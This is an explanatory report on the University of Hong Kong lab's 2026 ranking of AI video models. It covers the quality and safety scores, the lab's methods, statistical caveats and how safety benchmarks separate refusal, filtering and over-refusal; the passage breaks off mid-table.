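# The University of Hong Kong's 2026 ranking of AI video models, led by ByteDance's Seedance 2.0 Pro

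## The ranking, the laboratory behind it and the models compared

A video model is an AI system that generates a short video, often with sound, from a written instruction called a prompt. Many also accept images, video or audio in the prompt. In October 2026 the AI Evaluation Lab, a research group at the University of Hong Kong's business school, reported a test of 12 video models. Seedance 2.0 Pro, from ByteDance, the Chinese company behind TikTok, came first for quality, ahead of Google's Veo 3.1 and OpenAI's Sora 2 Pro. Seedance 2.0 Pro came sixth for safety, meaning how a model responds to prompts for harmful or unlawful content.

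The scores and placings given here for this study (the HKU study from here on) come from press accounts, not from the lab's own report. The business magazine Inc. Russia has the fullest account, with the six quality criteria, the main scores and the safety placings. The count of 12 models comes from *Китайская нейросеть обошла американских конкурентов по качеству видео*, an item in the Russian newspaper Vzglyad that credits the *South China Morning Post*. The two accounts agree on every score, such as 3.84 out of 5 for the visual quality of Seedance's clips, but this is weak confirmation because both may well draw on the same Hong Kong article. Sina's *港大重磅视频AI测评出炉* (2026), a repost of an item from the Chinese financial daily Yicai, is more independent. It confirms that the lab issued a report on the performance and safety of video models and includes comments from the lab's director, but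 it gives no scores.

Together, these accounts name only four of the 12 models. The fourth, Hailuo-2.3 from the Chinese company MiniMax, came first for safety and ninth for quality. Without the other eight names, a reader cannot tell whether a well-known rival ranked below Seedance or was not tested.

The study presented its results in the context of a boom in micro-dramas, which are serials with very short episodes made for watching on a phone. According to figures Inc. Russia takes from the study, producers in mainland China released about 430,000 micro-dramas in the first eight months of 2026, and more than 90% of new projects used generative AI. An article in the Hong Kong newspaper am730, *豆包反駁「中國逾半AI算力造爽劇」輿論 指出說法不實*, cites an unattributed estimate that 80% to 90% of AI micro-drama production uses Seedance.

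### How a video model works

Developers tried several designs before settling on one. According to Wang's *AI视频行业深度报告* (2026), a stockbroker's survey of the industry, the shift began in 2022, when researchers started combining diffusion with the transformer. Diffusion generates output by gradually removing noise, and the transformer is the kind of neural network behind chatbots. OpenAI showed with its first Sora model in 2024 that the combination worked well for video, and the main developers adopted it.

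Training comes first. The developer gathers a very large number of clips with captions, and a compression network turns each clip into a much smaller block of numbers. The training program then spoils the block by mixing in random noise, lightly in some cases and almost completely in others. In one common version the mixture is

x_t = (1 − t) · x_0 + t · ε

where x_0 is the clean clip, ε is pure noise, and t runs from 0 (no noise) to 1 (nothing but noise). The main network receives the spoiled block, the caption and the value of t, and has to estimate ε − x_0, which is the direction that leads from the clip towards the noise. After enough examples it can make a good estimate for mixtures it has never met.

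Generation runs the same process backwards. The model starts at t = 1, with a block of pure noise the size of the whole clip. It estimates the direction towards the noise and takes a small step the opposite way:

x_(t−Δ) = x_t − Δ · (the network's estimate)

It repeats this, often a few dozen times, using the prompt to guide the estimate at every step. Rough shapes and movements tend to settle early and fine texture late. When t reaches 0, a decoder expands the block into ordinary frames.

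In this basic scheme, the model generates all the frames of a clip together. The transformer cuts the block into small patches, each covering part of the picture for a short time, and adjusts each patch based on the others. These adjustments can keep a coat the same colour throughout the clip, but they sometimes fail when the clip is long or the scene is crowded.

A second model can add sound to a finished silent clip, but newer models generate sound and video together. The sound has its own block of numbers, which also begins as noise, and the network cleans both blocks at the same time, using each to help clean the other. This allows a voice to match the movement of the lips, or a bang to coincide with a door closing. ByteDance describes Seedance 2.0 as a single architecture that generates audio and video jointly, and Wang lists Sora 2 and Veo 3, the version before Veo 3.1, among the models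 that produce sound and picture together.

The network learns what footage looks like, and nothing in this procedure checks whether a clip obeys the laws of physics or whether a prompt is legal. It can show a glass falling convincingly because its training clips included falling glasses, but Wang lists physical plausibility, along with length, among the things this design still handles badly. Refusing dangerous prompts usually depends on filters and further training that the developer adds separately, so there is no strong reason to expect the model with the best-looking clips to be the most reliable at refusing them.

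### The AI Evaluation Lab and its record

Zhenhui (Jack) Jiang directs the HKU Business School AI Evaluation Lab and holds a chair in strategic information management at the school. On its web page, the lab promises transparent and unbiased evaluation. In August 2026 the page listed research on general language ability, image generation, image understanding, hallucination (when a model produces fluent but false statements) and two levels of reasoning, all of which the lab studied before video.

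The lab's earlier results have sometimes put Chinese models ahead and sometimes models from elsewhere, so they give only limited support to the suspicion that a Hong Kong ranking with a Chinese model on top reflects home bias.

The lab's image report came out in March 2025. In *AI Image Generation Evaluation Results Released*, Jiang, Wu and colleagues tested 15 dedicated image generators and 7 chatbots that can also handle pictures on two tasks, making a new image and revising an existing one. According to HKU Business School (2025), ByteDance's Dreamina and Doubao and Baidu's ERNIE Bot ranked among the best for image quality. Janus-Pro, from the Chinese company DeepSeek, did less well at making new images, although DeepSeek was then attracting worldwide attention. The lab also found that some of the models with good images were weak on safety, a split that appears again in the 2026 video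 ranking.

Two reports on reasoning followed in 2025. The August report, announced in HKU Business School's *港大經管學院發佈中文語境下AI「最強大腦」評測* (2025), covered 36 language models from China and the United States, with all the questions set in a Chinese-language context. OpenAI's o3 led on basic logic and Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash on reasoning about situations, but ByteDance's Doubao 1.5 Pro ranked first overall in its "thinking" mode, in which a model works through a problem before it answers. OpenAI's GPT-5 came second overall.

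The October report, dated the 15th in HKU Business School's *港大經管學院最新評測* (2025), used harder questions. It tested 37 models on questions that mix text with images and charts, and on problems from competitions such as the International Mathematical Olympiad. This time American models led. In HKU Business School's English release, GPT-5 in thinking mode scored 91 for accuracy on the mixed questions, and Doubao's thinking mode was joint fourth with 85. The gap was far wider on the Olympiad problems, where GPT-5 scored 48 overall and the best Chinese models, Alibaba's Qwen 3 in thinking mode and StepFun's Step R1-V-mini, scored 28. Doubao's thinking mode, the overall winner in August, shared 17th place with a score of 20.

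A lab that wanted to flatter Chinese companies would probably not have published that table. The two reports do show how far a model's rank can move when the same lab changes the questions. Language may matter too. Both tests took place in a Chinese-language context, and Jiang said in August 2025 that a model's reasoning is closely tied to its cultural and linguistic setting. Neither Inc. Russia nor Vzglyad gives the language of the video prompts, but if the lab also wrote those in Chinese, Chinese developers may have had some advantage.

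The lab has since run a test with no answer key. In HKU Business School's *在真實世界測試AI* (2026), published in July, ten AI agents each received $100,000 and traded currencies and other assets on live market data for six weeks. Alibaba's Qwen gained 9.9% and DeepSeek's model lost 15.1%. The order did not match the lab's reasoning rankings, and the lab concluded that leading on fixed tasks does not guarantee success in a changing environment. It also warned against judging long-term skill from six weeks of trading, which is fair because luck matters a lot over such a short period.

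Jiang drew a bolder conclusion from the video result in an interview that Sina reposted in November 2026. He said that Chinese models have a clearer advantage in video than in reasoning or image understanding, and that they are now well ahead overall. He added that they still fall short on safety and responsibility, and that developers who want to sell in Europe and America will meet resistance until they fix this. Inc. Russia is more cautious about the Chinese lead, noting that one test does not prove that every Chinese model is better than the American ones. Hailuo, for example, ranked ninth for quality.

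### The headline models and what had become of them

ByteDance began a limited test of Seedance 2.0 on 7 February 2026. According to Sing Tao Headline's *Seedance2.0｜AI生成逼真港产片式《龙珠》 真人素材应用煞停* (2026), it opened first to paying members of Jimeng, one of ByteDance's creative platforms, and the company soon barred users from uploading photographs or video of a real person as the subject of a clip. Anyone who wanted to appear in a clip through the Jimeng or Doubao apps had to record their own face and voice to prove their identity. ByteDance later added the model to CapCut, its video editor. Clips shown in the early months ran from 4 to 15 seconds, according to the software vendor iWeaver.

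The study lists the model as Seedance 2.0 Pro, but ByteDance's technical report on the 2.0 generation refers to Seedance 2.0 and a faster version, Seedance 2.0 Fast. ByteDance used "Pro" for an earlier model, Seedance 1.5 Pro. Neither Inc. Russia nor Vzglyad explains the label in the study, but it most likely means the full model rather than the Fast version. If so, the result may not apply to clips from the Fast version.

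Veo 3.1 is an October 2025 model from Google DeepMind, Google's AI laboratory. It typically makes 8-second clips, according to iWeaver, and generates dialogue, sound effects and background noise in the same pass as the picture. By August 2026 Google had a newer video model, Gemini Omni Flash. The Next Web's *China quietly won AI video* reported that it ranked first on a public leaderboard based on blind votes, followed by nine Chinese models.

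Sora 2 Pro was the higher tier of Sora 2, which OpenAI launched at the end of September 2025. According to iWeaver, it allowed the longest clips of the three models, up to 25 seconds, compared with 15 for the ordinary version of Sora 2. It was also the first of the three to be discontinued. According to *ByteDance Bids for Video Leadership*, an article in the AI newsletter The Batch, OpenAI announced in March 2026 that it would close both the Sora app and the API, the interface that lets other companies' software use the model. The article cites reports that daily users had fallen from about 1 million at launch to under 500,000, and that OpenAI had moved the computing power to coding and business products.

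Sora's app and website closed on 26 April 2026, and its API was due to close on 24 September, according to *Sora 為何停服,對你的工作流程意味著什麼* (2026), a blog post by the technology company UD. Estimates of Sora's running costs are rough. The Batch's figure of $1 million a day comes to about $30 million a month, while UD gives $8 million to $12 million a month, against less than $2 million in subscription income. On either estimate OpenAI was losing money on Sora, so the withdrawal is stronger evidence about cost and demand than about the quality of the clips.

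If OpenAI kept to that timetable, Sora 2 Pro had been gone for about a month when the ranking reached the press, and the lab must have generated its Sora clips before it was withdrawn. The winner was also no longer ByteDance's latest model. The company's research division, ByteDance Seed, launched Seedance 2.5 on 31 July with *One-take Creation, Flexible Referencing* (2026). The new model builds on the joint audio-video design of 2.0 and makes clips of up to 30 seconds in one pass. Users can extend a clip over several rounds, supply up to 30 images, 10 video clips and 10 audio clips as references, and edit a chosen moment by its timestamp.

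The headline comparison is therefore between models from roughly the winter of 2025–26. It is good evidence, as far as one test can be, of how ByteDance, Google and OpenAI ranked at that time, but much weaker evidence about the autumn of 2026, when OpenAI had left the field and ByteDance and Google offered newer models.

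## How the Hong Kong study scored video quality, and what it found

The lab judged the models' clips on six criteria and summarized the results in two scores out of 5. The visual score covers only the picture, and the audio-visual score also covers the sound. The lab tested safety separately. Seedance 2.0 Pro came first on both quality scores and, according to Inc. Russia, on all six criteria.

### The six criteria

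Inc. Russia names the criteria without defining them. The table below gives the ordinary meaning of each and shows how a clip might pass or fail, using one invented prompt: a waiter in a green apron carries a tray of glasses across a busy café, drops one glass and says "sorry".

| Criterion | Meaning | A pass | A failure |
|---|---|---|---|
| Visual consistency | People, objects and places keep their appearance | The waiter has the same face and apron from every angle | His face changes when the camera moves |
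| Physical realism | Things move and react as they would in life | The glass speeds up as it falls and breaks on the floor | The glass drifts down like a feather |
| Aesthetics | The picture is clear, well composed and well lit | Warm light, sharp detail, the waiter well placed in the frame | Muddy colours, with half the tray out of frame |
| Following instructions | The clip contains what the prompt specifies | One glass falls and the waiter apologises | He delivers the whole tray safely |
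| Sound quality | Voices and noises are clear and natural | A clear voice over a believable murmur of customers | A metallic voice with crackling behind it |
| Match of sound to picture | Sounds come at the right time and from the right source | The crash comes as the glass hits the floor | The crash comes early, or a customer's lips say "sorry" |

DoNews's *实测｜想做AI视频，不知道用哪款模型？* (2026), a hands-on test of four newer Chinese models, begins with complaints from professional AI video makers. They say the lead character's face changes between shots, noodles twist unnaturally when lifted with chopsticks, and the Chinese characters on shop signs are gibberish. The changing face is a failure of visual consistency, and the noodles are a failure of physical realism. The garbled signs don't clearly fit any of the six criteria, but a rater could mark them down for aesthetics, or for following instructions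 if the prompt specified the wording.

One mistake can also count twice. In *AI video supertest*, dantaylorwatt gave several models a prompt in which a frog hops onto a stack of books, the books wobble and settle, and the frog burps, then says "greetings!". Veo 3.1 managed the clay-animation style and the wobbling books, but its frog spoke too soon. A rater could mark that down for ignoring the prompt's order of events, for bad timing between sound and picture, or for both. In the clip from Alibaba's Wan 2.6, the burp came from one mouth and the greeting from another, so it might lose marks for consistency as well as sound. Seedance 2.0 and Kling 3.0, a model from the Chinese company Kuaishou, got all the main elements right.

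Unless the lab told its raters which score such mistakes should lower, some of the six scores will partly measure the same thing. Raters also tend to give a clip they like higher scores on everything, which psychologists call the halo effect. Seedance's six first places are therefore weaker evidence than the same result from six separate tests.

Physical realism probably overlaps least with the other criteria, because a clip can look superb and still be physically wrong. The Decoder's *New benchmark confirms AI video generators look stunning but still can't reason* gives the example of an instruction to make an apple drop from a branch. The clip may have smooth motion and attractive lighting even if the apple flies upwards or pops like a balloon. Raters can record that error in a separate realism score, but averaging the scores can still hide it. If the visual score is a plain average, a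 clip with 5 each for consistency, aesthetics and instructions but 1 for physical realism gets 4.0, which is more than Seedance averaged.

### The scores

Inc. Russia and Vzglyad give scores for three models. The last column of the table is an estimate, explained below, and does not come from the study.

| Model | Visual score | Audio-visual score | Implied mark for sound |
|---|---|---|---|
| Seedance 2.0 Pro | 3.84 | 3.86 | about 3.90 |
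| Veo 3.1 | 3.47 | 3.51 | about 3.59 |
| Sora 2 Pro | 3.27 | 3.35 | about 3.51 |

On the visual score, Seedance led Veo by 0.37 and Veo led Sora by 0.20. Neither press account gives the overall rank of Veo or Sora, so other models may have finished between them and Seedance. If several of those were Chinese, that would help explain Jiang's remark to Yicai, reposted by Sina, that Chinese models are now well ahead in video. The only other quality result in either account is Hailuo-2.3's ninth place.

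Counting sound raised all three scores, by 0.02 for Seedance, 0.04 for Veo and 0.08 for Sora. The press accounts contain no separate marks for sound, but a simple assumption gives an idea of them. Suppose, purely as an illustration, that the visual score V is the plain average of the four visual criteria and the audio-visual score A is the plain average of all six. The four visual marks then add up to 4V and the six marks together add up to 6A, so the average of the two sound marks is

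(6A − 4V) / 2 = 3A − 2V

For Seedance this gives 3 × 3.86 − 2 × 3.84 = 3.90. The same calculation gives 3.59 for Veo and 3.51 for Sora. Because of rounding, each published score could be off by up to 0.005, and each of these estimates by up to about 0.03.

On these estimates, Seedance leads Sora by 0.39 for sound, compared with 0.57 for picture, and Sora scores just below Veo for sound. If sound instead made up half of the audio-visual score, the sound scores would be 3.88 for Seedance, 3.55 for Veo and 3.43 for Sora, putting Sora further behind both. If the raters gave a new overall score after watching each clip with the sound on, the sound scores could not be worked out from the published scores.

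Although the weights are unpublished, Seedance would rank first under any set of weights because it led on every criterion.

Lower down the list, weights can matter a lot, because models often do better on one criterion and worse on another. 虎嗅网's *实测MiniMax H3与Seedance 2.5视频模型* (2026), an article on a Chinese business site, compared two models released on the same day in July 2026. The testers wrote a script for a fantasy film in which a fox runs into a natural history museum at midnight and meets a Tyrannosaurus skeleton coming to life. MiniMax's H3 kept the museum coherent and cinematic but left out most of the instructions for individual shots. Seedance 2.5 carried out the camera moves but muddled the building's layout. In a test with an advertisement, H3 again looked more polished and Seedance 2.5 completed more of the brief. Which model a judge preferred would depend on whether they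 cared more about instructions or a cinematic look.

The lower places are also hard to interpret because neither press account says whether the nine models besides Seedance, Veo and Sora generate sound. The lab could have given a silent model the lowest mark for both sound criteria, or left it out of the audio-visual ranking. If it gave the lowest mark, a model with excellent pictures would rank much lower, so the two rankings might differ for reasons that have little to do with sound quality.

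### Whether the gaps are larger than chance

A gap of 0.37 means little if it comes from only a few ratings. Inc. Russia and Vzglyad do not report how many prompts the lab used, how many clips it made with each model or who rated them. One can still calculate how many ratings would make such a gap meaningful.

Suppose, again as an illustration, that single ratings of a model's clips have a standard deviation of 1, meaning that they typically fall about one point from the model's average, and that every rating is independent of the rest. With n ratings for each of two models, the gap between their averages has a standard error of √(2/n), which is the typical size of the error due to chance. The usual 95% test requires the gap d to be at least 1.96 times the standard error. Solving for n gives

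n = 2 × (1.96 / d)²

Detecting the 0.37 gap between Seedance and Veo takes about 57 ratings per model. Halving a gap roughly quadruples the number of ratings needed, so the 0.20 gap between Veo and Sora takes about 193. Seedance's 0.57 lead over Sora takes about 24.

The observed gap would just pass at these numbers. Someone planning a study would want more, since an unlucky sample can make a real difference look smaller. To have an 80% chance of detecting a true gap of 0.37, the lab would need about 115 ratings per model.

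Using the same prompts for every model can reduce all these figures. Some prompts are hard for every model, such as a crowded fight scene, and others are easy, such as a cat asleep on a sofa. If each model had its own prompts, one of them might do badly just because it drew more fight scenes. With shared prompts, the lab can subtract one model's mark from the other's on each prompt and average the differences, and most of the effect of difficulty cancels out. If the correlation between the two models' marks on the same prompt is r, the required number becomes

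n = 2 × (1 − r) × (1.96 / d)²

With r = 0.5, the 57 ratings fall to 29 and the 193 fall to 97. If the models succeed and fail on quite different prompts, r is close to zero and the reduction disappears.

The number of ratings needed rises again if the ratings are not independent. When three people rate the same clip, their scores partly reflect whether the model happened to produce a good or bad one. Twenty prompts with three raters each would therefore produce 60 ratings per model that may not be enough to detect the gap of 0.37, though 60 independent ratings apparently would be. Adding raters also doesn't correct for an unrepresentative set of prompts.

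Suppose that the true gap between two models varies from prompt to prompt with a standard deviation of 0.8, and that differences between raters add a standard deviation of 1 to each comparison. With P prompts and R raters for each, the standard error of the average gap is

√(0.64 / P + 1 / (P × R))

With 20 prompts and ten raters each, the 200 comparisons give a standard error of 0.19, so a gap of 0.37 falls just short of significance at the 95% level. Spreading the same 200 comparisons over 100 prompts, with two raters each, lowers the standard error to 0.11 and makes the gap clearly significant. The number of different prompts is therefore the most useful missing figure, more so than the total number of ratings.

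Twelve models make 66 pairs, so even if all 12 were equally good, testing every pair at the 95% confidence level would find about three "significant" differences by chance. The model that finishes first in a large field has also usually had some luck, so its lead tends to shrink a little when someone repeats the test. Seedance's lead over Veo and Sora looks large enough to remain after allowing for both effects if the lab used enough prompts, perhaps 50 or more, but Veo's lead over Sora is much less secure.

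### The lab's 2025 image study as a precedent

The lab described its methods in detail in its March 2025 report on image generation. The video study may have used a different design, but the image study shows how the same group handled similar choices.

Jiang and colleagues scored image quality separately from safety, using different prompts and experts for each. They collected the quality prompts by surveying people with experience of AI image generation through the online platform Credamo, and by adapting prompts from image sites such as Lexica.art. One prompt was for a crayon-style drawing of a goat in glasses teaching a class of small animals. The prompts covered people, animals, landscapes and objects in styles from photography to oil painting.

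Experts with a background in art judged new images on three criteria: alignment with instructions (how accurately the picture showed what the prompt described), integrity (whether it was factually sound and obeyed real-world principles), and aesthetics (composition, colour harmony, clarity and creativity). These correspond closely to three of the four visual criteria in the video study, which are following instructions, physical realism and aesthetics. The other three video criteria cover change over time and sound, which a still image does not have.

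For new images, the experts looked at two pictures made from the same prompt and chose the better one, rather than giving each a mark out of a fixed total. Jiang and colleagues argued that choosing between two pictures is easier than marking them, and that it stops standards from drifting as a rater works through many pictures. They took steps to stop a picture's position or hints about its maker from influencing the choice. They then turned the choices into Elo ratings, where a higher number means that a model wins more comparisons. Elo ratings can depend on the order in which a program processes the comparisons, so the team recalculated them on many random resamples of the data, a technique called bootstrapping.

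ByteDance's Dreamina led the 22 models with 1,123 points, followed by Baidu's ERNIE Bot with 1,105, Midjourney v6.1 with 1,094 and ByteDance's Doubao with 1,084. OpenAI's GPT-4o was seventh with 1,058, Google's Imagen 3 was 14th with 1,000 and DeepSeek's Janus-Pro came last with 810. The team also sorted the models into five tiers, which suits a list where neighbours are often only a few points apart. Press accounts of the video study mention no tiers.

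The image study did use scores for its second task, revising an existing picture. Only 13 of the models could do this. Three experts independently rated each revised picture from 1 to 7. The team thought that comparing two revisions at once would be too demanding, because the experts also had to keep the original picture and the instructions in mind. Doubao averaged 5.30, Dreamina 5.20, ERNIE Bot 5.16 and GPT-4o 5.02. The lowest average was 3.05, for Baidu's older Wenxin Yige 2.

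Direct choices and marks produced similar rankings. Among the 13 models that did both tasks, the top seven for new images were also the top seven for revision, although an eighth model tied for seventh place. Midjourney fell from third of the 13 to joint seventh, and Doubao rose from fourth to first. The comparison is not a clean test because the tasks differed as well as the methods. It suggests that experienced raters using a fixed scale can separate strong models from weak ones, but gives less reason to trust the exact order near the top.

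The video scores out of 5 look more like the marks for revised pictures than like Elo ratings. If the lab used human raters for video, a fixed scale would have been practical, since comparing 12 models in pairs would take 66 comparisons per prompt and each clip takes time to watch. In 2025 Jiang and colleagues criticised rankings that use software or a language model as the judge, calling them prone to bias and lacking in transparency. This makes it more likely that the lab used human raters for the video study too, although neither press account confirms it.

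### What marks on a fixed scale can show

Unlike choices between pairs of clips, rubric scores (marks against stated criteria) can show where a model is strong or weak, provided the lab publishes the marks for each criterion. They can also show that every model is bad at something. In the 虎嗅网 test, both H3 and Seedance 2.5 failed a third task, generating footage from several cameras at once for training robots. A rubric would have given both models low marks, even though one would still have won a comparison between their clips.

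The top score of 3.84 out of 5 was more than a point below the maximum, so whoever marked the winner's clips saw noticeable faults in the average one. How serious those faults were depends on what the marks meant, and neither press account describes the scale beyond its maximum. One lab might use 4 for "good enough to publish" and another for "one small error".

Marks also depend on who gives them, since a strict rater may rarely go above 3 while a generous one may give 4 to anything watchable. This does little harm to the ranking if every rater marks every model, because strictness then affects all the models equally. If different people mark different models, a generous rater can lift one model by more than the gap between Veo and Sora. Labs normally check how far raters agree, and some act on disagreement. The Tsinghua University researchers whose work The Decoder covered employed 15 people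 to rate clips from 13 video models, and had clips rated again when the raters disagreed strongly. The image study had three raters for each revised picture, but its report gives no figure for their agreement.

The choice of prompts can unintentionally favour a model. Prompts about two people talking reward realistic faces and lip movements, which matter a great deal in the micro-dramas that the study used as its background, while prompts about sport or machinery put more weight on physical realism. The language of the prompts can also favour a model. A model trained mostly on English captions may misread a Chinese idiom or render a Chinese shop sign badly, and then lose marks on instruction-following even though its pictures are as good as other models'. The lab could measure the effect of language by running the same prompts in Chinese and English and comparing the rankings.

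Model settings can be as important as the prompt. In the 虎嗅网 comparison, the testers used Seedance 2.5 through a creative assistant called Xiaoyunque (小云雀), which limited its output to 720p, while they accessed H3 another way, with different output settings. 虎嗅网 therefore warned readers not to attribute differences in sharpness to the models alone. Sora 2 Pro could also make much longer clips than Veo 3.1, and a longer clip leaves more time for a face to change or an object to vanish. If the lab used each model's longest setting, Sora may have lost marks because its clips were longer. If the lab used the same short length for every model, the scores left out an ability that some users would pay for.

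Finally, the same prompt gives a different clip each time, because generation starts from random noise. A tester can score the first clip or make several and score the best, and the two methods can produce different winners. Suppose model A averages 3.6 on a prompt, with a standard deviation of 0.3 between attempts, and model B averages 3.4, with a standard deviation of 0.6. On first attempts, A leads by 0.2 on average. If the tester makes four clips with each model and scores are normally distributed, the best clip will be about one standard deviation above the model's average, so A reaches about 3.9 and B about 4.0.

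Chinese users call these repeated attempts "drawing cards" (抽卡), and they are expensive. Testers at DoNews spent about 100 yuan on a few clips, and they compared the models on failed attempts and generation speed as well as how well they followed instructions. A score based on first attempts is more useful to someone on a tight budget, while one based on the best of several attempts is more useful to a studio that can afford to discard three clips out of four. Neither press account specifies which kind of score the HKU study used.

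## How the study tested safety, and what sixth place means

The safety test used five kinds of prompt, which Inc. Russia lists as misinformation, violence, discrimination, illegal acts and copyright infringement. Some of the 12 models produced undesirable clips in response. Hailuo-2.3 came first in the test and Seedance 2.0 Pro came sixth.

Neither Inc. Russia nor Vzglyad reports any safety scores or where Veo 3.1 and Sora 2 Pro ranked. Without scores, a middle rank is hard to interpret. In the lab's 2025 image study, the model in sixth place for safety scored 4.27 out of 7, well behind GPT-4o's 6.04. But the models in fourth to tenth place were all within half a point of each other, so a slightly different set of prompts could have moved the sixth model several places. If the video scores are as close together, Seedance's rank shows only that it was neither among the best nor the worst.

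### How the lab may have marked the responses

The image study is the best available guide to how safety was marked. Jiang and colleagues adapted its safety prompts from public collections, including the Aegis AI Content Safety Dataset and VLGuard. Experts on language models rated each response from 1 to 7. A response scored 1 if the model made the image as requested, and 7 if it declined and pointed out the safety or social problem with the request.

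On this scale, a model that blocks a request without explanation doesn't get full marks. That helps chatbots, which can explain their refusals. The seven chatbots in the image study averaged 4.66 for safety, compared with 3.21 for the 15 dedicated image generators. If the lab kept the scale for video, an app that explains its refusals would have scored higher than one that only shows an error message, even if both blocked the same requests.

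Poor image quality also does little to raise a model's safety score, because a bad picture of a forbidden scene still counts as an attempt to provide it. DeepSeek's Janus-Pro, for example, came last of 22 for image quality and 21st for safety, with a safety score of 2.19.

The categories may have changed between the two studies. The image prompts also covered privacy and portrait rights (the use of a person's likeness), but Inc. Russia's list for video includes neither. That list does include misinformation, which was not a separate category for images. Inc. Russia may have shortened the list, but if the lab did drop privacy and portrait rights, ByteDance's controls on real faces would have done little to improve Seedance's safety ranking.

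### Chinese and American models on safety

Vzglyad reports that Chinese video models beat the leading American ones on visual quality but trail them on safety. The safest model in the study, Hailuo-2.3, is Chinese, but Chinese models could still be less safe on average. For example, if eight of the 12 models were Chinese and four American, with Hailuo first, the American models second to fifth, Seedance sixth and the other Chinese models below it, the average place would be 3.5 for the American models and 8 for the Chinese ones.

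In the image study, the top places for safety did not reflect the national averages. GPT-4o came first and Google's Gemini 1.5 Pro third, but the eight models that the lab classed as American averaged 3.66, slightly below the 3.68 of the 14 Chinese models. Midjourney, Stable Diffusion and Playground, all near the bottom, pulled the American average down. Vzglyad gives no figures for its comparison, so the gap in the video study could be between averages or only between a few well-known models.

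Jiang told Yicai that Chinese models fall short on safety and responsibility, which offers some support for Vzglyad's version. His remark deserves more weight than a newspaper's summary because he knows the full results. However, in the item that Sina reposted, he compares Chinese models with others only on performance. On safety, he may have meant that they fall short of what Western customers and regulators expect, which could also be true of American models.

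He had made a similar point in March 2025, before the lab tested any video models. When HKU Business School released the image results, he called for China to balance innovation and content quality with safety and responsibility. His prediction that safety gaps will hold Chinese developers back in Western markets is plausible, but the safety ranking is a poor test of it, because a film company in Los Angeles may care much more about copyright than about a model's average across five categories.

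### Refusal, filtering and inability

A model can avoid producing a harmful clip for three quite different reasons:

- **Refusal.** The developer has trained the model to decline such requests, or to steer away from the forbidden content.
- **Filtering.** Separate software blocks the prompt before generation starts, or checks the finished clip and withholds it.
- **Inability.** The model attempts the scene but is too weak to make it recognisable.

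A filter is part of the product, not the model, so a phone app may have one that doesn't apply when another company's software connects to the same model. The developer can also tighten or loosen the filter without releasing a new model. A model trained to refuse is more likely to keep refusing wherever it runs. If a model is safe because it isn't capable of making harmful videos, that safety will probably disappear when the developer releases a better version.

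*VMDT* (Potter, Wang and colleagues, 2025), a set of tests for the trustworthiness of video AI, measured refusals separately from harmful results. It tested seven video models with 780 prompts in 13 risk categories. Some of the risks are specific to video, such as flashing that can trigger epileptic seizures, or events that are harmful only when seen in sequence. The test design was split evenly between direct harmful requests and requests that hid the harmful intent behind innocent-looking wording. GPT-4o judged ten frames from each clip and agreed with human raters 86% of the time.

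The table shows the averages for four of the seven models. The last column is the third divided by the second, assuming the third counts all prompts, not just those the model accepted.

| Model | Requests not refused | Harmful videos | Harmful videos per accepted request |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nova Reel (Amazon) | 37% | 10% | about 27% |
| Luma | 75% | 17% | about 23% |
| VideoCrafter2 | 100% | 24% | 24% |
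| Pika | 97% | 40% | about 41% |

Nova Reel produced the fewest harmful videos, but its advantage came from refusing requests. When it accepted one, it was no safer than VideoCrafter2, an open-source model that refused nothing. VideoCrafter2 still produced far fewer harmful videos than Pika, which refused almost nothing.

The results for disguised requests suggest why. VideoCrafter2's share of harmful videos fell from 34% for direct requests to 14% for disguised ones, although it accepted every request of both kinds. A model with good safeguards should find disguised requests harder to handle safely. Potter and colleagues therefore attribute the fall to the models' limited ability to turn indirect wording into the harmful scene. Nova Reel followed the pattern expected of a guarded system. It accepted 19% of direct requests and 54% of disguised ones, and its share of harmful videos rose slightly,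 from 8% to 11%. Two members of the team work for Amazon, which makes Nova Reel, so it would be useful for an outside group to repeat that result.

Hailuo-2.3 ranked first on safety and ninth for quality. Its safety rank is probably due more to refusal or filtering than to an inability to make harmful videos, though the reported results cannot distinguish refusal from filtering. Most of the study's harmful categories do not require outstanding pictures, and a model can show a fight or a copyrighted character without matching Seedance's quality. If the lab reused the scale from its image study, a clumsy attempt at harmful content would also have received a low mark.

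### The cost of refusing too much

A strict filter can also block legitimate work. A system could get a perfect safety score by refusing every request, including harmless ones. A hypothetical test shows what a tester needs to record. Each model receives 100 harmful prompts and 100 harmless prompts that look risky, such as a stage fight with rubber swords or a history lesson about a war.

| Invented model | Harmful requests blocked | Harmful clips made | Harmless requests blocked |
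|---|---|---|---|
| A | 80 | 15 | 5 |
| B | 90 | 5 | 60 |
| C | 0 | 15 | 0 |

B ranks first whether the tester counts blocked requests or harmful clips, but it also rejects 60 of the 100 harmless requests, which would make it frustrating to use. A and C made the same number of harmful clips. A blocked most of the harmful requests, while C accepted all of them and usually failed to produce the scene. One simple way to score both kinds of request is to average the percentage of harmful requests blocked and the percentage of harmless requests allowed, which gives A 87.5%, B 65% and C 50%.

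Researchers already do this for images. *OVERT* (2025), a benchmark for over-refusal, has 4,600 harmless prompts that look risky and a companion set of 1,785 harmful ones, in nine categories. Press accounts of the HKU study mention no harmless prompts in the safety test. Hailuo may have come first because it distinguishes well between harmful and harmless requests, like A, or because it blocks anything that looks suspicious, like B. The difference would matter to a studio choosing a model for crime dramas.

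### Whether quality and safety pull apart

Inc. Russia concludes from the video results that realistic clips and limits on dangerous content do not always go together. Only two models have known places on both lists: Seedance, first for quality and sixth for safety, and Hailuo, ninth for quality and first for safety. Two models are too few to show that better quality comes at the expense of safety.

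A rank correlation shows how little two models can establish. It is 1 when two rankings have the same order, −1 when one is the reverse of the other, and about 0 when they are unrelated. For n models without ties the formula is

ρ = 1 − 6 Σd² / (n(n² − 1))

where d is the difference between a model's two places. Seedance contributes 5² = 25 to the sum and Hailuo 8² = 64. Depending on how the other ten models fill the remaining places, ρ for all 12 could be anything from about −0.81 to 0.68. The known results are compatible with a strong trade-off and also with quality and safety mostly rising together.

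The image study's quality and safety rankings, both published in full, are unrelated. The rank correlation is about 0.01 across all 22 models and just as close to zero among the 15 dedicated generators. Some of the models with the best images did badly on safety. ByteDance's Dreamina ranked first for quality and 18th for safety, and Midjourney ranked third and 20th. But GPT-4o ranked seventh for quality and first for safety, while Janus-Pro was near the bottom of both lists.

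*SafeGen-Bench* (Ma, Liu and colleagues, 2026), a more recent video benchmark, does report a trade-off. It tested five models that animate a starting image according to a text instruction, using 392 pairs of images and instructions in ten categories. In many pairs, the image and the instruction each look harmless but are harmful together, as when a user supplies a picture of two rival politicians and asks the model to make them hug. GPT-4o rated how unsafe each clip was, and another AI system rated quality.

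| Model | Unsafety (lower is safer) | Quality |
|---|---|---|
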